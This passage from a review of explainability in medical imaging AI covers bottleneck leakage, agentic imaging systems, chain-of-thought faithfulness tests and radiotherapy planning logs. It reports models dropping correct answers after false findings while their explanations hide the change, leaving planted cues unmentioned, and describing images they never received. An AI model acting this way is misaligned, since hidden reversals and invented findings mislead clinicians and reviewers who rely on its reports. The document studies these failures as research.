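which converts to an 86% probability of cancer. A radiologist who sees a smooth margin can change the first score to 0. The total drops to −0.2 and the probability to 45%. She knows exactly how much the margin contributed. The mammogram network that Barnett and colleagues built is close to this design, since it computes malignancy from three scores for the type of edge.

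In 2018, De Fauw and colleagues described a system that splits the analysis of eye scans between two networks. The first turns a three-dimensional scan of the retina into a map of tissue types, including pockets of fluid. The second uses only the map to recommend how urgently the patient needs a specialist. An eye doctor can compare the map with the scan to see whether the first network missed any fluid. The split also made it easier to adapt the system to another make of scanner, because only the first network had to be retrained. The step from the map to the referral is still opaque, so a doctor who accepts the map but disagrees with the urgency has little information about how the system reached its recommendation.

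### Leakage

The radiologist's correction works as intended only if the finding scores mean what their names suggest. Leakage occurs when the scores also carry other information that helps the second stage predict the diagnosis.

For example, images from a cancer centre may have a characteristic grain, and patients there are more likely to have cancer. If developers train both stages together to get the diagnosis right, the first stage might learn to score a nodule's position as 0.97 in images with this grain and 0.99 in all others. A radiologist would read both scores as "upper lobe", but a second stage that is itself a neural network could learn to treat them very differently. If the radiologist then rounds the score to 1, she also erases the hidden signal, and the diagnosis may change for a reason unrelated to the nodule's position.

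The finding scores have a lot of room for such signals. Five yes-or-no findings have only 32 possible combinations, while five scores from 0 to 1 with two decimal places have more than ten billion. Developers can test for leakage by rounding every score to yes or no and measuring how much accuracy falls. A small drop doesn't prove leakage, because rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty. Developers can also train a small model to guess the hospital from the scores. If it does better than a model that uses the radiologists' own findings, the scores contain extra information. A third test is to give the second stage the correct findings instead of the scores. If its diagnoses get worse, it was probably relying on something other than the findings.

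Training the first stage separately on radiologists' findings, and passing only yes-or-no answers to the second stage, removes most of the opportunity for leakage. But the second stage then treats a margin with a 55% chance of being spiky as definitely spiky. Accuracy can also suffer if the list of findings is incomplete, because leakage can supply information that the list leaves out.

### VERA

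No imaging study seems to use the term "factored cognition". Three systems from 2026 share much of its structure, but their developers build on work in medical AI and tool-using agents rather than on factored cognition research.

*Visual Harness Scales General VLMs to Medical Images* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA, software that gives a general vision-language model a set of tools, a memory and two checks. The model can move through a scan, zoom in, view a spot in three planes and take measurements. VERA saves every image the model receives, with its location and display settings. It also saves every measurement with the tool and inputs that produced it, so a reviewer can trace a figure such as 7.0 mm to the measurement behind it.

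The checks start once the model has submitted an answer. The first, the evidence map, divides the search area into cells and estimates how many findings the model may have missed in each. Every view lowers a cell's estimate $m$:

$$m_{\text{new}}=m(1-qf)$$

Here $f$ is the share of the cell in view, and $q$ rises with the resolution. In a made-up example, viewing the whole cell ($f=1$) at $q=0.6$ lowers the estimated number of missed findings from 0.10 to 0.04. If the total for all cells is still above a set limit, VERA makes the model look again.

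The second check, the evidence verifier, has the model compare its finding with lookalikes, such as a blood vessel that looks round in cross-section. The verifier then updates the probability that the finding is real. If that probability starts at 50%, a verdict the model gives with 90% confidence raises it to 82% after a thorough inspection (a reliability of 0.8), but only to 58% after a hasty one (0.2). The verifier also checks that the numbers in the answer match saved measurements. The process ends after at most three rounds.

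The table shows some of the results as percentages, without and with VERA. The nodule column gives the share of nodules found, and the other two columns give the share of correct answers about a tumour that the model first had to locate.

| Model | Lung nodules on CT | Lung tumour on CT | Brain tumour on MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 → 28.2 | 37.5 → 40.0 | 68.2 → 85.8 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 3.5 → 29.4 | 58.8 → 45.0 | 64.8 → 53.2 |
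| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.2 → 60.0 | 55.0 → 78.8 | 87.9 → 91.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.8 → 69.2 | 63.7 → 81.2 | 86.7 → 95.4 |

The gains on nodules are large, but in the paper's examples the models without VERA received only 16 slices or video frames, and a small nodule can easily fall between slices. With Qwen, a plain agent that could browse and zoom but had no structured memory or checks found 14.1% of the nodules. VERA found 28.2%, and removing its evidence map brought it back to 14.1%, so the map does seem to help. But the score counts only the nodules found, so false alarms don't lower it.

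VERA made Gemma worse on six of the 11 tasks and made even GPT-6.1 Sol worse on heart ultrasound. Removing the verifier lowered Qwen's accuracy at measuring the spleen from 98.3% to 70.0%, but raised its accuracy at measuring lung tumours from 75.6% to 82.2%. Wan and colleagues used only public datasets, and they concede that some of the commercial models may have been trained on the same images.

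VERA's log is good evidence of what the model examined and where its numbers came from, but weaker evidence that the model analyzed it properly. The map shows that the software displayed a region at a certain resolution, but a model can still miss a nodule in the middle of a sharp image.

### MedTRACE

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MedTRACE*, describe a system that makes diagnoses from health records, chest X-rays and heart tracings (ECGs). It starts with a list of likely diagnoses and estimates whether it has enough evidence. If not, it calls a tool to mark a region of the image, fetch a guideline or a similar case, or extract findings from text. A verifier labels each result as supporting a diagnosis, contradicting it or insufficient, and the system updates the probability of each diagnosis $h$:

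$$p_{\text{new}}(h)\propto p(h)\,e^{\eta\,[S(h)-C(h)]}$$

where $S$ is the accumulated support, $C$ is the accumulated contradiction and $\eta$ sets how strongly they count.

In the MedTRACE paper's example, cloudy areas on an X-ray first suggest pneumonia. The tools then find a raised blood marker of heart strain, a normal white cell count, no fever and an enlarged heart, and the probability of heart failure rises from 39% to 89%. A doctor can check each of these findings. Together they explain the rise well, but not the initial 39%, which came from a network that had processed the record, the X-ray and the ECG together. MedTRACE is not a true bottleneck, because information can reach the diagnosis without passing through the listed evidence.

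MedTRACE diagnosed 81.7% of cases correctly, compared with 77.5% for CARE, the best competing system. The difference is 4.2 percentage points, which the abstract reports as a relative improvement of 5.4%. Removing the verifier lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and removing the evidence memory lowered it by 2.9.

Lu and colleagues also count unsupported errors, which are wrong diagnoses whose evidence doesn't match what experts marked. The rate was 8.3% for MedTRACE and 11.5% for CARE. If these rates cover the same cases as the accuracy figures, MedTRACE was wrong in 18.3% of cases, including 10.0% of cases where its evidence did match the experts' choice. More than half of its mistakes would then look well supported to a reviewer who checked only the evidence.

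### Step-CoT

In *Step-CoT*, Fan, Ou and colleagues (2026) divide the reading of a chest X-ray into seven fixed steps. The first step is to decide whether anything is abnormal. The next five describe the abnormality's distribution, pattern, location, shape and effects on nearby structures, and the last gives the diagnosis. They used a language model to extract the answers for each step from radiologists' reports on 10,068 X-ray studies, and a physician reviewed the results.

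The steps depend on each other because a shared memory carries information between them. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) uses the term "process supervision" for chains of dependent steps like this one and "factored cognition" for mostly independent parts. A reviewer can still check every answer in a dependent chain, but a mistake in the first step can affect all the others.

Training on the steps raised the diagnostic accuracy of six existing models by 3.8 to 9.3 percentage points. Fan and colleagues' own network reached an accuracy of 78.3%, but its sensitivity was only 46.0%. More than half of the X-rays were normal, so the accuracy figure overstates how well the network recognises disease.

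Without the shared memory, accuracy fell to 65.5% at the diagnosis step and from 91.8% to 73.7% at the first step. The first step has no earlier findings to use, so the memory must do more than pass on findings. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy would fall if the steps were only isolated from each other, as in the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues.

Fan and colleagues use attention maps that narrow from the whole chest to the lesion as the steps progress to show that the chain is traceable. A more direct test would be to change the answer at one step, for example from the right lung to the left, and see whether the later answers also change.

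### How much the checks have to catch

Suppose a diagnosis takes five steps, each of which is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is

$$0.95^5\approx0.77$$

If a check catches and corrects 80% of the errors at each step, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%:

$$0.99^5\approx0.95$$

Without checks, the divided system may well be worse than an undivided one. If a single model gets 85% of diagnoses right, the checks have to catch at least 36% of the errors at each step for the divided system to get all five steps right 85% of the time. This comparison slightly understates the divided system's accuracy, because a wrong step doesn't always change the result, as with the nodule's margin.

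In practice the errors will be correlated. If the software picks the wrong nodule, it will probably get the size, margin and growth wrong too. This correlation makes it more likely that all five steps are right, and if the errors always coincided, the probability would be 95% even without checks. But it also makes errors harder to detect, because the wrong answers all describe the same wrong nodule, so they agree with each other and will pass a consistency check.

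Checking helps least when the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the step it checks. If a model checks its own work and repeats most of its mistakes, it might catch only 20% of them. The error rate per step is then 4%, and all five steps are right about 82% of the time, not much better than with no check. A measuring tool or a person is usually a better checker because their errors have different causes. VERA's verifier may have the same problem as a model checking its own work, because the confidence it uses comes from the model that reported the finding.

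Checking five steps per scan at 20 seconds each would take a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day about 83 minutes, and few can spare that long. Checking only the answers that could change the recommendation would save much of that time. In the nodule example, the radiologist would check the earlier diameter first and might not check the smoking history.

### Questions that are missing or hard to divide

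Every answer in the nodule tree could be right while a second nodule goes unmentioned, because no sub-question covers additional nodules. Dayanandan and Lall (2025), in *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches*, cite an estimate that under-reading accounts for 42% of errors in clinical imaging. Under-reading includes cases where the reader finds one abnormality and stops looking.

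Their prototype follows a routine that doctors already use for chest X-rays: airway, breathing, circulation, diaphragm, everything else. The clinician can correct the software at each stage. The researchers interviewed 16 clinicians, including a cardiac surgeon and a psychiatrist but no radiologist, and several liked the fixed order. The interviews can't show whether the order would help clinicians miss fewer findings. A fixed order and VERA's evidence map both make it less likely that a region goes unexamined, but neither can add a question that its designers didn't think of, such as whether the earlier scan belongs to the same patient.

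Other questions are hard to divide. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. A radiologist learns what a worrying nodule looks like from thousands of scans. Software could replace the question about the margin with questions about the number, length and thickness of the spikes, which a tool could measure, but the measurements may still not match her impression. It is probably better to keep the margin as one question and record the answer as a judgement, even if nobody can trace it further.

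### Agents that give up a correct answer

An agent that answers one step correctly may abandon that answer if it later receives a false finding. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports a pilot audit in which four Claude models answered 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images, first from the image alone and then again after receiving a false finding that contradicted the correct answer. The false finding was presented either as the output of an image-analysis tool that the model had called or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

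| Model | False finding from the tool | False finding attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The mention of a radiologist may not explain the difference. The tool's finding arrived as structured data, and only if the model called the tool, while the other finding was ordinary text in the conversation. Sonnet 5 called the tool in only 8 of its 15 cases, so it never received the false finding in the other 7. The exact rates are imprecise because Roy and colleagues used so few cases, far short of the 251 questions they had planned, but the difference was in the same direction for all four models.

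In 16 of 18 cases, Opus 5 gave the same answer whether the tool returned the correct finding or the false one. It seems to have mostly ignored the tool, which makes its resistance to the false result less reassuring. If the model that combines the answers to sub-questions ignores them, the tree of sub-questions doesn't explain the result.

The written explanations almost never revealed that the model had changed its answer. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that the diaphragm had its normal dome shape. After the false claim, it wrote that the dome was gone and that this agreed with the radiologist. Someone who read only the second explanation would take it for an independent reading of the image.

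Telling the models to verify automated findings against the image lowered Haiku 4.5's rate from 83% to 50%, though with so few cases the drop could be chance. The system's design may offer better protection, because a claim can't influence a step that receives only the image. If the software also saves each answer before passing on anyone else's, as Roy and colleagues did, a reviewer can compare the answers from before and after and find any reversal that the explanation leaves out.

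## Written reasoning, and whether it reflects how the model decided

When Opus 5 rewrote its description of a diaphragm to fit a false claim, the change could be detected only from the earlier version of its text. It is similarly uncertain whether reasoning traces in general reflect how a model decided. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer. Radiologists can read it without technical training, and it often resembles what a colleague would write.

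Many developers treat this text as an explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. Of the 35 about medical AI, 14 made central claims that depend on the text reflecting how the model works. Barez and colleagues argue that the text is a faithful explanation only if its steps affect the answer, the answer rests on those steps, and the text leaves out nothing important. They also ask for sound logic, although a faithful account of a model that reasons badly would have to include the bad logic.

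### Explanations written with the answer in hand

In a vision-language model, one network turns the scan into a series of embeddings, and a language model receives these together with the question. The language model then writes one word or piece of a word at a time, based on the image, the question and everything it has written so far. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore influence the answer. But the model still has the image and the question when it picks the answer, so it may rely on them alone.

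Models learn to write such text from examples, and the authors of those examples often know the answer. Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *OPENMEDREASON*, describe a collection of about 450,000 medical questions with images, answers and reasoning. About 196,000 of them come from figures in biomedical articles, and the procedure for these has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5 mini, writes an exam-style question and its answer from a figure and the article's text about it.
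2. OctoMed, a medical vision-language model, receives the image, the article text, the question and the correct answer. It drafts reasoning that explains why the answer is correct.
3. GPT-5 mini removes claims that the image and the article don't support, and rewrites the rest so that it runs from the findings to the answer.
4. A language model discards examples whose reasoning is unsupported or doesn't justify the answer.

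The prompt for the third step includes the instruction "Do not state that a target answer was provided." It also bans any mention of the caption or article and discourages hedging. Hiding the sources makes practical sense, since a model reading a new scan won't have them. But the resulting text reads as if someone reached the conclusion by studying the image, even though the answer was supplied beforehand.

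Baghbanzadeh and colleagues then trained the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these examples, and in a second stage rewarded it for correct answers. Neither stage checks the text against what happens inside the network, so the training doesn't penalise convincing text that the model didn't use to reach its answer. This doesn't prove that the finished model rationalises, because nobody gives it the answer to a new case.

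The project's quality checks don't test this either. An internist judged the reasoning faithful to the image context in all 100 cases reviewed, but "faithful" here means that it agreed with the source. A separate score measures how many expected points a model's reasoning mentions and gets right. On image findings, training raised the share mentioned from 45% to 74%, and the share of those described correctly from 76% to 88%. The network that processes the image stayed fixed during training. The score can't show whether the language model learned to extract more from the same image data or learned what such explanations usually mention.

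Reasoning from people avoids some of this. *CheXthought* (2026) collects 103,592 reasoning traces from 501 radiologists and records where they directed their attention on the X-rays. The traces are better examples for a model to imitate, but a model that writes like a radiologist may still reach its answers differently.

### Editing one detail

A tester can check whether the reasoning influences the answer by changing one decisive detail in it and letting the model finish. Suppose the question is whether there is fluid around the left lung, and the model writes that there is fluid on the left. The tester changes "left" to "right". If the answer switches from yes to no, the text influenced it. As a control, the tester can reword the sentence without changing its meaning, which shouldn't change the answer.

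Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) ran this test on two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, in *Position, Not Provenance*. Each model answered 1,000 questions from VQA-RAD, a set of 3,515 questions and answers that clinicians wrote about roughly 315 radiology images. GPT-4o-mini then edited one detail in each piece of reasoning, such as the side, size, severity or presence of a finding, and stated which answer the edited version implied. The main results cover closed questions, mostly yes-or-no, for which the edit should have changed the answer, about 470 for LLaVA-Med and 400 for MedGemma.

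If the tester pastes the edited text into the prompt, a changed answer may only show that the model follows any text it is given. Bhowal and Mahanta therefore also put the edited text where the model's own reasoning normally goes, so that the model continued from it as if it had written it. In further runs, they removed the instruction to rely on the text, or changed only the text's stated source. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

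| What the model received | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded text as "evidence" | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Edited text as "evidence", with an instruction to rely only on it | 36.3 | 55.9 |
| The same, with a blank grey image | 38.7 | 68.3 |
| Edited text as "evidence", no instruction | 38.0 | 46.9 |
| Edited text as the model's "own earlier finding" | 18.4 | 45.9 |
| Edited text as a senior radiologist's note | 26.8 | 46.1 |
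| Edited text as a medical student's note | 25.3 | 42.5 |
| Reworded text in place of the model's reasoning | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Edited text in place of the model's reasoning | 76.2 | 61.6 |

A stricter count includes only answers that changed to the one the edit implied. For LLaVA-Med, this was 33.3% when the text was presented as evidence and 73.5% when it replaced the model's own reasoning. For MedGemma, it was 55.9% and 61.6%. On questions that qualified for both versions of the test, the difference was 39.8 percentage points for LLaVA-Med and 4.9 for MedGemma, and MedGemma's is only just distinguishable from chance. So the same model can look mostly unfaithful or mostly faithful depending on how the tester presents the edit.

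Deference also differed between the models. Dropping the instruction lowered MedGemma's rate by 9 points, about a sixth of the effect, but made no clear difference to LLaVA-Med. MedGemma followed a senior radiologist slightly more often than a student, while LLaVA-Med showed no clear difference. LLaVA-Med was least likely to follow text described as its own earlier finding, although it usually followed the same text when it replaced the model's own reasoning. Telling a model what "you previously found" is therefore not equivalent to keeping its original reasoning in place.

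The effect of an edit also depended on the type of detail changed. When edited text replaced the model's reasoning, changing whether a finding was present produced the implied answer 86.0% of the time for LLaVA-Med and 74.3% for MedGemma. Changing the side of the body did so only 17.2% and 47.4% of the time, respectively. The side-of-the-body figures are based on 29 and 38 questions, but a mismatch between the side given in the reasoning and the side behind the answer can lead to treatment in the wrong place.

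Bhowal and Mahanta conclude that both models use their stated reasoning on most of these questions, and that the reasoning shows a reader what produced the answer. The second claim goes too far. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 11 words. In one example, it states that the heart's outline appears enlarged, which would already answer a question about whether the heart is enlarged. About 60% of the edits to LLaVA-Med's reasoning changed whether something was present or absent. If the model changes its answer to match such an edit, this shows that it keeps its answer consistent with the previous sentence, but not why it would have written "enlarged" in the first place.

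The test also can't fully distinguish reasoning from deference. Placing the text where the model's own output would go removes any named source to defer to, but a model that goes along with any text it is given would still pass. LLaVA-Med changed its answer almost as often with the real image as with a blank one, so having the real image did little to counter the effect of the edited text. The study covers only two small models and one dataset, and no expert checked the implied answers.

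An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have used the reasoning and corrected the planted error from the image. Barez and colleagues describe models that write a wrong intermediate result and then continue with the right one without mentioning the correction.

There is other evidence that written reasoning affects answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, found that models often did worse on medical image questions when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. Wu and colleagues think the models misread subtle details in the image and then build on the mistake in later steps.

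Editing a model's written reasoning can't reveal what the model left out, so researchers plant a cue in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In non-medical tests that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Bhowal and Mahanta describe similar work on chest X-rays by Moll and colleagues, whose cues were fake radiologist opinions, leaked answers and marked regions. Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did.

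### Hiding the region that the reasoning cites

The masking test for heatmaps also works on a region that the reasoning cites, such as a cloudy area in the right lower lung. If hiding it lowers the probability of the answer more than hiding another area does, something in the region affected the answer. But the model might have responded to something else there, such as a tube, rather than the cloudiness its text describes. As with heatmaps, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the region.

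In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) first selected cases in which they knew which region of the image had mattered to the model's answer. They asked six open models whether a finding was present and kept only the correct answers. They then used an image-editing model to remove the finding from the region experts had marked, and kept the case only if the answer flipped. Finally, they edited the rest of the image and kept the case only if the answer stayed the same.

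They then asked the models to point to their evidence. When the models had answered without reasoning first, the average intersection over union between their boxes and the marked region was only 2% to 8%, depending on the dataset. The low overlap may be partly because the models are bad at giving coordinates. But the box a model draws around its supposed evidence is still a poor guide to what it used, even when it demonstrably used the right region.

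Their own method, MedFocus, doesn't ask the model. It blacks out one anatomical region at a time, such as the heart, and measures how much less likely the model's original text becomes:

$$\Delta_c=\sum_t \max\bigl(0,\ \log p(y_t\mid x)-\log p(y_t\mid x_c)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the scan, $x_c$ is the scan without region $c$, and $y_t$ is the word at position $t$. Each probability also depends on the question and the earlier words. If hiding the heart lowers the probability of "enlarged" from 0.8 to 0.2, that word adds about 1.39 to the total. If the probability of "the" falls from 0.99 to 0.98, it adds only 0.01. This shows which words depended on which part of the scan. In the same direct-answer cases, the regions MedFocus picked overlapped the marked ones by 15% to 54%.

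A low score for a word can be misleading. Once the text contains "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), the word "enlarged" remains likely later even when the heart is hidden, because the earlier word predicts it.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Seek Evidence*, tried to build checkable evidence into the process. Their agent estimates the probability of a finding on a chest X-ray, such as an enlarged heart. It can then call a separate tool for evidence, commit to a conclusion, abstain or stop. The tool returns a score and sometimes a region, and software mixes the score into the estimate:

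$$p_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,p+\alpha\,p_{\text{evidence}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the evidence. A reviewer can follow every change in the probability, which is a real advantage over free text.

They measured performance on 200 cases with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 if the finding is present, 0 if it isn't). Lower scores are better. The agent scored 0.491 without the tool and 0.403 with it, after being trained on when to call it. Even the best version did worse than answering 50% for every case, which would score 0.25 without using any information about the patient.

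Huang and colleagues tested faithfulness by masking the relevant region in the 77 cases where the agent had used evidence, then running the agent again. The Brier score worsened from 0.441 to 0.470. They present this as proof that the evidence contributed to the decision, but they report no comparison with masking a random region in these cases, and hiding any part of an X-ray might worsen the score by a similar amount. They also describe the evidence score in this version as non-visual, so it is unclear how masking part of the image would remove that evidence. When the agent used the tool's visual score instead, its Brier score was 0.499, slightly worse than without evidence.

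In a separate test of the tool alone, masking its chosen region didn't lower its score at all. Huang and colleagues explain that the tool then finds the next-best region. That is possible, but masking a random region for comparison also gave a drop of exactly zero. The same result would appear if the tool had marked no region, and in its main mode it returns only a score for the whole image.

### Changing or removing the image

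A tester can also replace the scan and see whether the reasoning still describes the same findings. The two scans have to differ in the finding being tested, because two normal hearts should get the same description. If the model describes a fracture in the first scan and again in a second scan without one, the second description didn't come from the scan, and the first may not have either.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) proposes a more targeted version that edits only the feature an explanation cites. The tester then asks the question again and checks whether the new answer and explanation both fit the edited image. Even if they do, the test doesn't show that the cited feature determined the original answer.

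Reasoning written before an answer can be less faithful than an explanation written after it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed objects from images and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. Across eight open models, explanations written after the answer mentioned the influential objects more consistently than reasoning written before it.

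*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked for diagnoses from missing medical images, it reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanomas, more often than normal results. If an upload fails in a hospital, a model could therefore write a detailed report on a scan it never received.

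Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. It used patterns in the questions and answer options to score higher than every leading model they tested and higher than radiologists. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations, so a convincing description of an X-ray is weak evidence that a model examined the image.

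On six benchmarks, leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. For some of the tests, this is less bad than it sounds, because random guessing can keep a similar share. The VQA-RAD questions in this experiment were all yes-or-no, so random guessing would score about 50%, which is 71% of the accuracy of a model that scored 70% with the images.

These experiments show that models can write such text without an image, but not that they ignore an image when they have one, a limit Asadi and colleagues accept. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour with the image present. They labelled a response as suspect if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. For VQA-RAD, a simple classifier could recognise suspect responses from the internal activity of two open models 72% to 75% of the time,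 compared with 50% by chance. The label is approximate because a model can use the image and still give the answer it would have guessed without it.

### Steps that a radiologist can check

One reply is that the reasoning doesn't have to be faithful if a radiologist can confirm each step and the steps establish the answer. A mathematician can likewise accept a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. This argument works well for only some kinds of sentence.

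| Sentence in the reasoning | How a radiologist could check it |
|---|---|
| "There is a 7 mm nodule in the right upper lobe." | Look at the place and measure it |
| "It was 6 mm in March." | Open the earlier scan |
| "The guideline advises a repeat scan in 3 months." | Open the guideline |
| "The smooth margin makes cancer less likely." | Check the general claim, but not how much weight the model gave it |
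| "A blood vessel was considered and ruled out." | Look for a vessel, but the scan can't show whether the model did |
| "Confidence is high." | Only by comparing stated confidence with results across many patients |

Readers can check the sentences that name a place, a measurement or a document. Developers can make this easier by asking the model for a fixed structure. According to *CORTEX* (2026), most medical models of this kind answer without writing any reasoning first, and almost all existing step-by-step reasoning is free-form text. *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides expert-annotated training data that links reasoning steps to boxes on 12,000 medical images. A model trained this way can show where to look for each finding, but the results of Xiong and colleagues suggest that its boxes may not reliably show what it used.

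A model can get intermediate steps right and still reach the wrong diagnosis. In a failed case from *UR²-MLLM* (2026), a system that writes chest X-ray reports, the model correctly recognised over-inflated lungs and located the heart and the right side of the diaphragm. It then reported heart failure with fluid in the lungs, an enlarged heart and fluid around the right lung, none of which the radiologist confirmed. The paper argues that the reasoning is still valuable. A developer can use it to see that the mistake came after the model had located the structures, but a radiologist who checked only the locations would have missed the mistake.

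A rationalisation can also consist entirely of true statements. To justify a diagnosis of pneumonia, a model can list the cloudy area and the fever but leave out the enlarged heart that points to heart failure. Training on examples that argue for a known answer with little hedging may well teach models to do this. Checking each sentence wouldn't reveal the omission. The radiologist has to search the rest of the scan for evidence against the diagnosis, so the written reasoning can't replace a full reading.

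## Explaining radiotherapy and surgical plans

A diagnosis is usually right or wrong, but a radiation plan has no single right answer to compare it with. Two experienced planners can produce different plans for the same patient, and an oncologist might reasonably approve either, because the goals conflict. Raising the dose at the edge of a tumour usually also raises the dose to the neighbouring organ. An explanation of a plan therefore has to include what the planner gave up and what the patient got in return.

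On the other hand, a reviewer can recompute much more of a plan than of a diagnosis. Planning software divides each beam into narrow beamlets and the patient's body into small blocks called voxels. The dose is then

$$d=Ax$$

where $x$ lists the intensities of the beamlets and $A$ holds the dose that each beamlet gives each voxel per unit of intensity. If a voxel gets 0.5 Gy per unit from one beamlet and 0.2 Gy from another, intensities of 80 and 50 give it 50 Gy. Anyone with $A$ and $x$ can repeat this calculation. It is the choice of $x$ that needs explaining, and that choice depends on several earlier steps.

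| Step | Trace to keep | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Outline the target and the organs | The software's outline, the version the oncologist approved, and any clinical notes the software used | Move an outline slightly and recalculate the DVH |
| Set the prescription and the limits | Each limit, whether it is firm, and who changed it | Compare the limits with the protocol |
| Predict a suitable dose | The network's version, its inputs and the predicted dose | Change one input and run the network again |
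| Optimise the plan | The settings and resulting doses of every attempt, including failed ones | Change one setting and optimise again |
| Review the plan | The independent dose calculation, the physicist's objections and the decision | Repeat the calculation |

### Outlines and predicted doses

The right outline for a target can depend on facts that aren't in the scan, such as the stage of the tumour or the type of surgery the patient has had. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026), a review, describes LLMSeg, a system that outlines breast cancer targets from a 3D scan and the patient's clinical notes. On two external test sets, LLMSeg scored 0.822 and 0.844 for overlap with the reference outlines, where 1 is perfect, while a version that used only the scan scored 0.731 and 0.444.

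The notes affect such a system's output, so a heatmap of the scan would explain only part of it. A tester could change the tumour stage in the notes, keep the scan the same, and see which part of the outline moves.

A physicist can also easily check how much a plan depends on an outline. Suppose the maximum dose to a cochlea is 8.6 Gy and the limit is 9 Gy. If the physicist moves the outline 1 mm towards the tumour and the maximum rises to 9.7 Gy, the plan meets the limit only if the outline is accurate to within a millimetre. This test uses the existing dose, so the physicist doesn't have to optimise the plan again.

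Some systems next use a neural network to predict a suitable dose for every voxel. The beams may not be able to produce the predicted dose, as Miao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *RadOncGym*, so the software must search for a deliverable plan that comes close. An unwelcome dose can therefore come from either the prediction or the search. If a salivary gland gets 27 Gy and the network predicted 27 Gy, the dose came from the prediction. If the network predicted 22 Gy, the search added the other 5 Gy. Telling these cases apart requires a log of both the predicted and final doses.

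Testers can investigate a prediction by changing its inputs. The model in *Conditional Diffusion Model with Anatomical-Dose Dual Constraints* (2025) takes the anatomy, treatment technique, tumour site, prescription and organ limits as inputs. If a tester lowers the limit for one organ and the predicted dose there doesn't change, the limit had little influence. The tester also has to fix the diffusion model's random starting point, because otherwise two runs can differ by chance.

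Accuracy figures are less informative about a single patient. *Learning the Dose Manifold* (2026) reports an error of 1.57 Gy for its model, LaDose, and 1.23 Gy for a more conventional network. LaDose's median error for each tumour site was within 0.4 Gy of its overall median. This suggests that the model isn't especially weak at any one site, but it doesn't explain why the model put 30 Gy at a given point. Users can also steer LaDose towards their own preferences, so the trace has to include the steering settings.

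A more direct explanation exists for a simpler kind of prediction. *Predictive Dosimetry in PSMA-Targeted Radiopharmaceutical Therapies* (2025) deals with radioactive drugs that travel to prostate cancer cells. It uses SHAP, a post hoc method that splits a prediction into an average and a contribution from each input:

$$\hat y=\phi_0+\sum_j\phi_j$$

An explanation might break a predicted tumour dose of 42 Gy into an average of 40 Gy, plus 6 Gy because the tumour takes up the drug well, minus 4 Gy because it is large (these numbers are made up). A short list like this works when a model predicts one number from a few named inputs. But a dose map contains a prediction for each of its many voxels, and the inputs include a whole scan, so a similar list would be too long to read.

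### Why the dose could not go lower

An oncologist who sees that part of the jaw will receive 70 Gy may ask whether the plan could have spared it more. Saying that the optimiser couldn't lower the dose is a weak answer, because different settings might have lowered it.

A log of planning attempts gives a better explanation. *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) connects GPT-4.1 to Eclipse, a commercial planning system. At each step, the model receives the current doses, the penalty for every unmet objective and the results of earlier steps. It writes out its reasoning, then sets new dose limits for the optimiser.

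For one patient, the dose to the jawbone (mandible) had to stay below 70 Gy. The agent tightened the optimiser's limit as far as 58 Gy, but the dose stayed at about 70 Gy while the penalty rose sharply. The agent then relaxed the limit, writing that further sparing was difficult and might harm coverage of the target. A physicist can check this explanation against the recorded limits, doses and penalties, which makes it far more useful than it would be without them. However, the records cover only one series of settings. Relaxing the limit on a neighbouring organ, for example, might have allowed the optimiser to spare the jaw.

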